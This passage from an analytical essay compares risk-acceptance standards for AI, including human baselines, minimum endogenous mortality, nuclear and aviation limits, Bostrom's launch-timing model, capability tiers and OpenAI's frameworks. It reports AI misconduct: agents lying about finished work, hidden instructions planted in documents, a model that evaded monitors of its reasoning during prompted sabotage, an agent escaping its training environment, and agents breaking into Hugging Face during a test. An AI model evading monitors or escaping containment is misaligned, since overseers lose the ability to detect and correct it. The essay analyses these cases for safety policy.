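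Evaluators should first decide which people the baseline should represent and then recruit enough of them. For a health-advice model, fifty medical students would be a poor substitute for experienced nurses. People and models should answer the same questions with comparable instructions and scoring. Evaluators should also consider how much effort participants make, since an unpaid volunteer who rushes through a hundred questions will make the model look better than it is. They should report the uncertainty in the human score and publish enough detail for others to check it.

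Sample size alone can change the result. Suppose nurses answer 90 of 100 questions correctly and the model answers 93. With so few questions, the nurses' true score could easily be between 84% and 96%, so the model's lead could be due to chance.

The tools and time each side should get are harder to settle. A nurse on a real advice line can look up a drug, ask a colleague or call the patient back. A test that forbids this measures what nurses remember rather than how safely they work. Giving the model the same few minutes as a nurse may also be unrealistic, because it can answer in seconds or make many attempts. For a safety decision, the fairest comparison is usually between the person and the model as each would actually work, with their normal tools, time and supervision.

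A good baseline still covers only the tasks in the test. Waymo can count crashes because every car does the same job, but the developer of a general-purpose model would need a separate baseline for each job, measured on a different group of people. For many of the model's uses, nobody will have collected that baseline.

### As trustworthy as the person who would do the job

An AI agent may have access to bank accounts, medical records or a company's computer systems, where it could do harm on purpose as well as by mistake. Under one proposed standard, an organisation may give an agent a job once the agent is at least as trustworthy as the person who would otherwise do it.

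The argument is similar to Kalra and Groves's. A hospital can't prove that a new clerk will never sell patients' records, but it hires clerks anyway. If it demanded such proof from an agent, it would leave the work to people who might be less reliable. *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (Clymer, 2025) considers how this kind of handover might work in AI development. Clymer argues that safety researchers should aim to replace themselves safely with AI agents, which could then take on the harder problem of making superhuman AI safe.

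Clymer's case needs a higher standard than the clerk's. A human manager may notice if the hospital's agent misuses records and take away its access, but people may no longer be able to tell when something has gone wrong if agents take over the research that checks whether other agents are safe. It isn't enough for agents doing that research to match an ordinary, closely supervised employee.

Besides skill, an evaluator would need to compare how often the agent and employees each exceed their authority, conceal mistakes or lie about finished work, and how easily outsiders can manipulate them. A criminal might send a clerk a fake email from the manager, or hide instructions to the agent in a document it has to read.

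People's safety record also reflects the controls they work under. A clerk who sells patient records may lose the job or go to prison, and many organisations require two people to approve a large payment. The threat of punishment doesn't deter an agent the way it deters a clerk, but the hospital can log everything the agent does and restrict its access more tightly. The comparison should therefore be between the clerk under the usual controls and the agent under its own.

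There is much less evidence about this kind of trustworthiness than about skill. The scheming tests by OpenAI and Apollo Research measured behaviour in artificial situations and did not measure how often people do the same. Employers' records of fraud and data theft include only the cases they discovered. Serious misconduct is also rare, so a direct comparison requires many trials. If clerks misuse one request in a million, the agent would have to handle about three million requests without misusing any for a tester to be 95% confident that it is no worse.

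Even an agent that was as safe as the clerk on every request could cause more harm in total. If the hospital's clerks handle a million requests a year, one misuse in a million means about one incident a year. At the same rate, an agent cheap enough to handle a hundred million requests a year would cause about a hundred incidents, and many could happen at once if every copy shared the same fault.

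## Small compared with natural risk

If nobody has measured how much harm people cause when doing a job, a regulator can compare the AI system's risk with the risk of death people already face. Under minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), a rule German transport engineers apply, a new system may add only slightly to the death rate of the safest age group.

### Deriving the limit

In developed countries the safest age group is children of about 5 to 15. Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, a set of Norwegian lecture slides, put this group's death rate at 2 in 10,000 a year. A new transport system must not increase that rate significantly, and the rule sets the largest permitted increase at 1 in 100,000 a year, a twentieth of the starting rate:

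(2 ÷ 10,000) ÷ 20 = 1 ÷ 100,000

The same increase is proportionally smaller for everyone else, because they already face a higher risk. The limit is a tenth of HSE's upper limit for the public and ten times the level HSE calls broadly acceptable.

Haugen and Rausand count deaths from "technological facts" as endogenous, including those from work, machines, transport and sport, although the word suggests deaths from disease. Koopman describes MEM more broadly, as allowing a minimal increase over the population's existing death rates. The starting rate is therefore better understood as ordinary background risk than as strictly natural risk.

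For the health-advice agent, the limit allows 100 deaths a year among 10 million users. The agent passes with 65 deaths, and so does its rival with 80. The telephone service, with 100, is at the limit. But the seriously ill users in the earlier example had a risk of 1 in 2,000, which is fifty times the limit.

IEC's *Railway applications* (2025), the international standard derived from EN 50126, gives MEM in an annex as one example of an acceptance criterion, so railways don't have to use it. The annex also covers "differential risk aversion", a stricter rule for accidents that kill many people. The faulty update, which could kill 5,000 users, adds an average individual risk of 1 in 2 million a year. That is a twentieth of the normal limit, so the agent would fail only if the rule made the limit more than twenty times stricter for an accident of that size.

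### The American nuclear goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted similar goals for nuclear power plants in 1986, but with a much smaller fraction. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For the population nearby, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. Many companies had wanted 1%.

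Suppose ordinary accidents kill 1 in 2,000 people a year. The goal for accidents would then allow a reactor to add a yearly risk of death of at most 1 in 2 million. For the health-advice agent's 10 million users, that limit would be 5 deaths a year, and the agent would far exceed it.

The goals were a policy statement, not a regulation, but they influenced how the NRC decided whether to require changes at existing plants. NRC staff noted that the goals do not address environmental damage or the protection of workers. Such goals can leave out a great deal of harm. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan forced more than 100,000 people from their homes but caused few, if any, prompt deaths from radiation. MEM would have a similar gap for AI, because an agent that emptied a million bank accounts without killing anyone would meet the criterion.

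### Advantages of a background rate

A background death rate changes slowly and doesn't depend on how careful one industry is. If every AI company lowered its safeguards, the MEM limit would stay at 1 in 100,000.

Designers also know the limit before they build anything. The designer of the first driverless shuttle has no earlier shuttle to match, but can still design for an individual risk below 1 in 100,000.

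They still have to estimate the new system's own risk, which is often the harder half of the comparison. Aven (2007) points out in *On the Ethical Justification for the Use of Risk Acceptance Criteria* that using fixed limits assumes somebody can measure risk accurately. The limit for the health-advice agent is again 100 deaths, so it has the same room for error as in the comparison with the telephone service.

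### Objections to MEM

A risk can be natural or familiar without being acceptable. People spend heavily on fighting disease, so it may seem complacent to measure technology's risks against those of disease, as the engineer Chauncey Starr did in 1969. A defender of MEM can fairly reply that the background rate only provides a scale, and that the limit is a small fraction of it. But that doesn't explain why the fraction should be a twentieth when the NRC chose a thousandth.

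MEM also doesn't account for benefits. Suppose a health-advice agent caused 110 deaths a year but replaced a service that caused 200. The agent would fail MEM, although switching to it would save 90 lives a year. Aven notes that such limits treat low accident risk as valuable in itself and apply regardless of cost. That makes sense when a company imposes a risk on strangers who gain nothing, such as people living beside a railway, but less sense for a health service whose users bear the risk and also benefit.

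If twenty systems each used their full allowance, together they would double a child's background risk. AI makes this kind of accumulation more likely because a developer can turn one model into hundreds of products, each of which might count as a separate system. If a person used thirty AI services that each added a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, the combined risk would be 3 in 10,000 a year, more than the rate MEM started from. A regulator could respond by giving each general-purpose model a single allowance for all its uses, but the developer would then have to know what those uses were.

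The limit would also change if regulators kept recalculating it. If better medicine and safer roads halved the children's death rate, the limit would fall to 1 in 200,000, and the health-advice agent would be allowed 50 deaths. The agent would then fail with 65 deaths, although it had not changed. A good argument for recalculating is that a richer and safer society may reasonably expect more from its machines.

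Recalculating the limit is harder to defend when the background rate rises. If twenty new systems used their full allowances, the background rate would rise to 4 in 10,000, and the next system would be allowed twice as much risk. Regulators can prevent this by keeping the limit at 1 in 100,000, but the background rate would then explain only how the limit was first chosen.

A talk announced in *Safetronic 2025*, a conference programme from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, argues that MEM, GAMAB, ALARP and positive risk balance are all inconsistent with the incident record of mature safety-critical systems in cars. It proposes aiming for effectively no incidents across a whole fleet. MEM can look lax at that scale. If 10 million people each drove a car with the same brake controller, MEM would allow the controller to cause 100 deaths a year among them.

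### How long humanity has survived

MEM protects individuals, but the same idea can apply to the survival of the species. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) asked how likely natural hazards such as asteroids and volcanoes are to wipe out humanity in a given year. Some hazards may be unknown, so they worked from how long humans have already survived instead of adding up the known hazards.

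If the chance of extinction is a constant *μ* a year, the probability of surviving *t* years is *e*<sup>−*μt*</sup>. Fossils show that modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. At an extinction rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would be about 10%, so that rate is a less certain upper bound.

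| Record of survival | Yearly rate that gives a 10% chance of surviving so long | Yearly rate that gives a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans including an older Moroccan fossil, 315,000 years | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Estimates of extinction risk based on humanity's survival so far can be too low, because nobody would be left to record the cases in which humanity died out early. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested the size of this bias with four models of how long a species takes to become able to study its own past. The bias is small if a species could reach that point early by chance. This is because, with a very high extinction rate, most of the few species that reached it would have done so quickly and would find only a short history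 behind them. In their simplest model, the bias changes the bounds on the extinction rate by less than a factor of two.

The bias is severe only if becoming scientific takes a nearly fixed time of almost 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe. The bounds also fit other evidence, including mammal extinction rates and how long other human species survived.

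These bounds don't apply to risks that earlier humans never faced. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues exclude nuclear weapons and man-made climate change, and they caution against dismissing the risks of technologies such as artificial general intelligence. They conclude that man-made extinction risks are probably greater than natural ones, although they admit this is much more speculative.

The natural rate can still help show how large a claimed AI risk is. A model with a 1% chance of causing human extinction would add as much risk as 870 years of natural hazards at 1 in 87,000 a year, or 8,700 years at 1 in 870,000. But a regulator should not set the permitted level of risk at these bounds. They are the highest rates compatible with the evidence, and the true rate may be far lower. A shorter fossil record would give higher bounds, so a limit based on them would allow more risk because people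 knew less.

### Particle colliders and cosmic rays

Physicists have used nature's record to defend a new technology, the particle collider. Some people feared that powerful colliders might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or trigger vacuum collapse, a change in empty space that would destroy everything it reached. Physicists replied that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been causing collisions at least as energetic for billions of years without destroying the Earth, the Moon or the stars. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list vacuum collapse as rarer than once in a billion years.

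The comparison isn't exact, because anything a cosmic ray creates tends to fly through the Earth, while the products of a head-on collision in a collider may be slow enough to stay. Physicists therefore also pointed to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop such products and have survived the same bombardment. Unless the reasoning contains an error, their survival is much stronger evidence of safety than a few years of operating a collider without harm could provide.

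The argument works because a sufficiently similar process, at least as intense, has already occurred in nature an enormous number of times. AI has no such precedent, because no natural process trains a system on much of the world's writing, copies it millions of times and gives the copies access to computers.

The closest natural parallel to AI may be the evolution of human intelligence. This is only one example, and it isn't reassuring, because humans probably drove some related species to extinction, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note. Biological species competing for land and food are too different from AI systems for this to be much evidence of how likely an AI catastrophe is, but it does mean that nature can't be used as proof of safety.

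Some individual dangers from AI have partial natural counterparts. For example, an analyst could compare the risk of an AI-designed disease with the record of natural epidemics. But a designer could combine traits that seldom occur together in nature, so humanity's survival of past epidemics would not show that it could survive a designed one.

### Natural deaths as a cost of delay

The natural death rate can also be a reason to take risks. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts deaths from ageing and disease as a harm of delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that superintelligence could prevent many of these deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing. He compares humanity to a heart patient who will certainly die without a risky operation.

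His calculation considers only people who are already alive. In its simplest form, they have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. The second figure assumes that everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it increases life expectancy when:

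(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the cure for ageing. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, for a total of 60, the threshold would be 33%.

Bostrom then allows for waiting while safety research reduces the risk. People die at a constant yearly rate of *m*<sub>0</sub> = 1/40 before the launch and *m*<sub>1</sub> = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The risk of catastrophe starts at *p*<sub>0</sub> and falls by a fixed fraction *g* each year. With *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), the delay that gives the longest life expectancy is:

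*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*<sub>0</sub>(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*) ÷ (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. The formula gives these delays:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 0.7 years | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
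| 50% | 0.6 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 0.7 years | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting reduces the risk very little if safety research is very slow, and a short wait is enough if research is very fast. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch under the formula is when it reaches about 19%. At that point, another year of research would save about 2% of people from the catastrophe, but about 2% would die during that year who would have survived an immediate launch.

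MEM would forbid this launch, because a 19% chance of death is about 19,000 times its yearly limit. Bostrom, by contrast, fully counts the lives that superintelligence might save.

Bostrom varies these assumptions and finds that valuing distant years less usually lengthens the delay, unless life after the launch would also be much better than life now. People who are averse to gambling with their lives should also wait longer. Giving extra weight to the interests of the old, the sick and the poor favours an earlier launch, because they have less to lose or less time to wait.

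In a more detailed version, safety research speeds up once developers have a complete system to study, then slows as they solve the easier problems. The best plan is then often to develop the system quickly and pause for months or a few years before deploying it. In another version, developers also test the system repeatedly, launching early if it keeps passing and waiting longer if it keeps failing. Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could push development into secret or military projects, or become permanent.

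### Replies to Bostrom

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for speeding up AI development, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A commenter on LessWrong objected that the paper's calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, and predicted that people would quote it in general support of going faster. Bostrom replied that he doesn't consider this viewpoint the whole truth, but that it may be part of a sensible view. The paper says that it doesn't support any particular policy. That answers the charge that Bostrom recommends a 97% risk, but not the worry about how others will use the number.

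An average also doesn't show who dies. In a footnote, Bostrom allows the risk to mean the expected fraction of people killed. If a launch were certain to kill 97% of people and gave the other 3% another 1,400 years each, the average would be 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years. That is more than 40, so the launch would be acceptable under the simplest model. Bostrom's later models reduce the value of very long lives, which makes such a launch less attractive, but a rule against sacrificing some people for others would forbid it outright.

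The model also exaggerates how many people die during a short delay, because it assumes a constant death rate, while most people with decades left to live are unlikely to die soon. A rate of 1 in 40 a year would mean 200 million deaths a year among 8 billion people, but the actual number is about 62 million (170,000 a day). With the actual rate in the formula, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year increases from 0.7 years to about 11 years. The correct figure would be somewhat lower, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age.

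Bostrom's case for a short pause just before deployment is less sensitive to this problem. He tested what would happen if the death rate fell to 1 in 1,400 before launch. The best pause did not become dramatically longer if people valued each future year 3% less than the one before. With a 1.5% discount, waits became longer, especially when the starting risk was very high.

The largest omission is future generations, which Bostrom left for later work. Someone who counts their lives has much more to lose from extinction than the remaining years of people now alive, so they have a stronger reason to wait. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, if future people count, even a very long delay in developing technology can be worthwhile when it reduces the risk of extinction.

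## Limits fixed in advance

MEM takes its number from the death rate. A regulator can also set a limit before anyone builds the system, regardless of existing risks. The limit may be a probability, or it may describe an ability that a system must not have without stronger safeguards.

The best-known limit is American aviation's, which is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives this as an example of a risk threshold, a limit on the estimated risk that a company or regulator will accept.

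### Dividing up one in a billion

A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight, so no manufacturer can test a new airliner long enough to show that it meets the limit. Instead, engineers work out what the limit requires of each part.

Suppose an airliner becomes uncontrollable only if three flight computers all fail in the same hour. If each computer fails once in 1,000 hours and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a billion (1,000<sup>3</sup>) hours. Fairly unreliable computers can therefore meet a very strict limit. But if any one of ten parts could bring down the aircraft by itself, their combined failure rate has to stay within that limit, so each may fail only once in 10 billion hours.

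The calculation is valid only if the computers fail independently. If all three run the same software, and a bug crashes all of them once in a million hours, the risk is 1,000 times the limit. Similarly, three copies of the health-advice agent that checked one another's advice would tend to make the same mistakes, so the operator couldn't multiply their error rates together.

Nuclear regulators set limits for different stages of an accident. Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that American operators must show that the yearly risk per reactor is below 1 in 10,000 for reactor failure and below 1 in a million for a large radioactive release. If every large release begins with a reactor failure, an operator exactly at the first limit needs a containment system that prevents a large release in 99 out of 100 failures. France sets a stricter limit for reactor failure,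 at 1 in 100,000.

### From a level of risk to a level of ability

AI companies mostly use *capability thresholds*, which describe what a model can do, such as guide a novice through making a known biological weapon. A risk threshold for the same danger would state how likely an attack may become and how much harm it would do. Koessler and colleagues also distinguish *compute thresholds*, based on the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU AI Act applies stricter rules to general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

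Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as an early filter. Developers can predict it before training, but it is a poor guide to danger. Capability thresholds would be the main trigger for safeguards, and risk thresholds would help set the capability thresholds.

An invented example shows how this would work. Suppose a regulator decides that a model may add no more than one biological attack every 500 years on average, or 0.002 a year. Analysts then trace the steps from the model's abilities to an attack. They estimate that 20 groups a year try to make such a weapon, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance of success, and that a model able to coach them through every step would raise the chance to 1 in 1,000. The model would add:

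20 × (0.001 − 0.0001) = 0.018 attacks a year

That is nine times the limit, so the ability to coach a group through every step becomes the capability threshold. A developer whose model crosses it needs safeguards that prevent at least 89% of the groups from getting this help. Developers can then test for the ability and the safeguards without re-estimating the total risk for each release.

The example also shows that a capability threshold alone indicates little about likelihood. If 200 groups were trying instead of 20, the same model would add ten times as many attacks, and the safeguards would have to stop about 99% of them. A test of the model's abilities would still give the same result.

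### Why not decide by the risk estimate alone

Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the better tool in principle. A company that sets one in advance has less room to persuade itself later that whatever risk its model poses is acceptable. It also has to act on its risk estimates, and it can choose whichever safeguards keep risk below the threshold. In 2024 they found that AI companies did not appear to have any.

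They nevertheless advise against letting risk estimates decide the matter for now, because the estimates are too unreliable and companies would have an incentive to make them low. In the invented example, a developer could assume that two groups a year would try to make the weapon, and outsiders would struggle to prove that number wrong. The developer's model would then add only 0.0018 attacks a year and need no safeguards.

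Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them, and to play a larger role if the estimates improve. This is sensible, but it protects less against wishful thinking, because a company that treats the limit as one consideration among several can still decide to exceed it.

### Per user, per hour or per model?

A numerical limit also needs a unit of exposure. The flight hour works well for aircraft because most of the people at risk are on board and an hour of flight involves much the same activity each time. But an hour of using a general-purpose model might involve correcting a student's essay or operating a company's bank account.

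The choice of unit can decide whether a system passes. The health-advice agent causes 65 deaths a year among 10 million users who each contact it once, or 6.5 per million contacts. If each user contacted it ten times a year instead, mostly with trivial questions, and deaths stayed at 65, the risk per contact would fall to 0.65 in a million. The agent would then meet a limit of one in a million per contact, although every user's yearly risk had not changed.

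A limit per hour of operation allows more failures when a developer runs more copies at once. If a million copies of an agent run continuously and each fails catastrophically once in a billion hours, one will fail about every 1,000 hours, or roughly every six weeks. Aviation's limit would be far too lax for such an agent if its failures were as serious as a plane crash.

Most of the people at risk from deliberate misuse aren't users. A limit on each model's yearly risk, like the nuclear limits for each reactor, would suit that danger better. But 100 reactors that each just met the American limit would together have one reactor failure a century on average. The risks from 100 dangerous models would add up in a similar way, so a regulator would also need a limit on the combined risk from all models.

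For the health-advice agent, a yearly limit per user is the natural choice, since its users are the people it may harm. The number still matters a great deal:

| Yearly limit per user | Deaths allowed among 10 million users | Agent's average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 10 | 65 | Fails |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 65 | Passes |

The stricter limit would rule out every service in the example, including a telephone line staffed only by alert nurses, which would cause 50 deaths. The agent would cause 35 even with both extra checks priced earlier. If the regulator applied the limit only to new systems, the existing telephone service would keep causing 100 deaths a year.

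Both limits also depend more on existing risks than they appear to. HSE chose 1 in a million by comparing it with the background risk of death, and 1 in 100,000 is the MEM limit.

### Tiers of expected harm

A regulator can define several levels of risk instead of one limit, and specify the safeguards for each. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an expert meeting convened by Oxford University's AI governance institute, suggests tiers such as "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable". In its illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm is acceptable and a 5% chance is unacceptable. For relatively insignificant harm, an 85% chance might be acceptable and a 95% chance unacceptable.

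These percentages only illustrate how a tier system would look. A 1% chance of serious harm would be an extraordinary risk to accept if "serious" meant thousands of deaths, so the tiers mean little until somebody defines the harm and the period over which its probability is measured.

Caputo and colleagues prefer numerical estimates wherever analysts can make them, then tiers based on scenarios, and, as a last resort, on ability. They think cyberattacks are a good place to start with numbers. Victims already report many attacks, and AI will probably exploit weak systems before strong ones, which gives analysts smaller incidents to learn from. They doubt that anyone can yet put useful numbers on loss of human control over AI, and consider damage to fundamental rights inherently hard to quantify.

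They also list ways in which capability tests mislead. A model may be weak overall but very good at one dangerous task. Testers may not find the best way to use it, so a test result shows only the least it can do. The danger also depends on who uses the model and how well potential victims are protected. Caputo and colleagues would have developers assign a tier before training and repeat the assessment until after release.

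### What the EU code requires

Governments and companies have mostly chosen capability thresholds. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced. Each company could choose its own level and define it by the model's capabilities, estimated risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model.

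The EU's code of practice is more specific. Measure 4.1 requires developers to define risk tiers by capability, including at least one tier higher than the model has reached, justify their criteria in writing, and include a safety margin. Adding risk estimates to the tiers is optional.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes how the company applies the code. It has three tiers each for cyberattacks, biological and similar weapons, and loss of control. As a safety margin, OpenAI treats a model as having crossed a threshold if the company can't rule that out, even without direct evidence. This deals well with tests that underestimate a model, but the framework doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be to rule a threshold out.

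The framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. This gives the severity part of a risk threshold, but OpenAI's rules for accepting risk don't set the other part, a maximum probability.

The second tier for biological and chemical weapons also contains a comparison. A model reaches this tier if it gives novices meaningful help beyond what the tools available in 2021 could give them. Those tools are a pre-AI baseline, like the one in Anthropic's threshold for new weapons.

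### Astra reaches the top tier

OpenAI's older policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. A model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached this level. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

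OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that by 18 August the company had also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. The new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. These were real burdens, though the threshold was not the only reason for them. The two-week pause came soon after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of hacking ability.

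OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold. Astra had broken out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the computer, and combined several flaws in an operating system to gain full control of it. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and released the model two days later, with tighter limits on access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

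The threshold therefore led OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards, but it did not keep the model off the market. That is how the policy was supposed to work, since it allows release once the safeguards are good enough. But judging whether they are good enough is difficult. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with hacking, it refused 91.5% of the requests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards may catch many of the rest, but OpenAI did not estimate how likely a severe attack remained, as a risk threshold would have required.

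OpenAI also announced during these weeks that it would change the Preparedness Framework. It said it needed a broader approach covering training as well as release, which could make the policy stricter. Still, a company that sets its own limit can change it just as a model arrives, which a nuclear operator cannot do. OpenAI's policy already let it lower its safeguards in some cases if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable protections.

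The EU code requires at least one tier to remain out of reach. The highest cyber tier in OpenAI's May framework has almost the same wording as the Critical threshold, so Astra appears to have reached it. If so, OpenAI needs a fourth tier. The rule forces developers to plan for the next level of danger, but it also means they must add a tier whenever a model reaches the highest one.

### Safety cases before training

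A test on a finished model comes too late if the model can do damage during training. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing any reinforcement learning on the most advanced models. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration because new abilities emerge unpredictably as models improve.

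*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes how the review in OpenAI's training safety guidelines would work. The training team must explain how it trains the model to behave, isolates it and monitors it. Another employee then writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the team's argument, and the team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and each of them can veto the training run. If nobody responds in time to a high-priority alert during training, the run pauses automatically.

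The automatic pause is most like a limit fixed in advance, because nobody has to decide to stop. The vetoes depend on the judgement of the company's own staff, and the guidelines set no level of risk that calls for a veto. But the vetoes do make it harder for one enthusiastic manager to push a run through.

### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

In OpenAI's latest proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that they argue humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI, meaning one that wants what its makers intended, if it were far beyond human understanding.

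All the leading developers would follow the same limits, so that cautious ones would not fall behind. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards.

OpenAI suggests measuring progress by *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub>, …, *p<sub>n</sub>* to the words that actually come next, its perplexity is:

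(*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p<sub>n</sub>*)<sup>−1/*n*</sup>

A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. A lower score is better. Developers could compare their models by perplexity if they tested them all on the same text and no model had seen it in training. But perplexity is even further from a measure of risk than the Critical threshold is, because two models with the same score could differ greatly in their hacking skills and safeguards. Someone would also have to work out which score corresponds to a given lead over people.

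The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This has already become harder for OpenAI. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model controls its written reasoning, which monitors read for signs of bad behaviour, better than its predecessor did. When testers asked it to commit certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes avoid detection. Without such prompting, it broke safety rules less often than its predecessor. In the May framework, one condition for the second loss-of-control tier is that a model can "reliably" evade detection, and a developer could argue for a long time about whether "sometimes" meets that condition.

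The proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. In a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since a developer that took the second principle seriously would have to stop if it lacked evidence for its safeguards. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped its isolated training environment. But that pause followed an incident, and developers cannot yet break the proposed limit because nobody has set it.

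Loosening the limits on ability can be reasonable if better safeguards keep the risk within a fixed limit. In the invented example of biological attacks, a developer whose safeguards stopped 99% of groups instead of 89% could release a model about ten times as helpful to attackers without increasing the risk. To check that the risk had stayed within its limit, a regulator would need to know what that limit was, and OpenAI has not proposed one.

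## Whether failures of different kinds can be compared

A regulator usually checks whether an AI system is safer than a person or an older machine by counting the failures on each side and comparing the totals. This assumes that both sides fail in roughly the same ways, only at different rates. AI systems differ from people in at least five ways that could make this assumption wrong. Copies of a model can all fail together. Models can do harm faster than anyone can stop them. An attacker who finds one weakness can exploit it repeatedly. Models make mistakes no trained person would make. And the threat of punishment doesn't restrain them as it restrains employees.

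### Copies that fail together

An office makes 10,000 decisions a year, each with a 1% chance of error. It can expect 100 errors a year on average, whether people or copies of a model make the decisions. If 10,000 people decide independently, the standard deviation, which measures how much the total typically varies from year to year, is:

√(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 10

Almost every year will then bring between 70 and 130 errors. But if copies of one model make every decision, and they share a single fault that has a 1% chance of appearing in a given year, the office will have either no errors or 10,000. The average is still 100, but the standard deviation is:

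10,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 995

Most real systems lie between these extremes. If *n* decisions each have error rate *p*, and errors in any two decisions have correlation *ρ* (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always occur together), the standard deviation of the number of errors is √(*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]).

| Correlation between errors | Average errors a year | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
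| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 315 |
| 1 | 100 | 995 |

A correlation of 0.01 would be almost impossible to notice in a small sample, but over 10,000 decisions it makes the total vary ten times as much as it would with no correlation.

A shared fault also makes a system look more reliable than it is. The office with the faulty model has a 90% chance of going ten years without an error (0.99<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.90), so its managers might conclude that the model is perfect.

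People can also fail together, for example when every doctor follows a medical guideline that is wrong. But many errors at once can do more harm than the same number spread over a year. A hospital can find and treat 100 patients who received the wrong medicine over a year, but it would struggle with 10,000 on the same day.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

The office could protect itself by using several models. If ten models each made 1,000 of the decisions, and their faults were independent, the standard deviation would fall from 995 to 315. But research suggests that language models' mistakes are far from independent.

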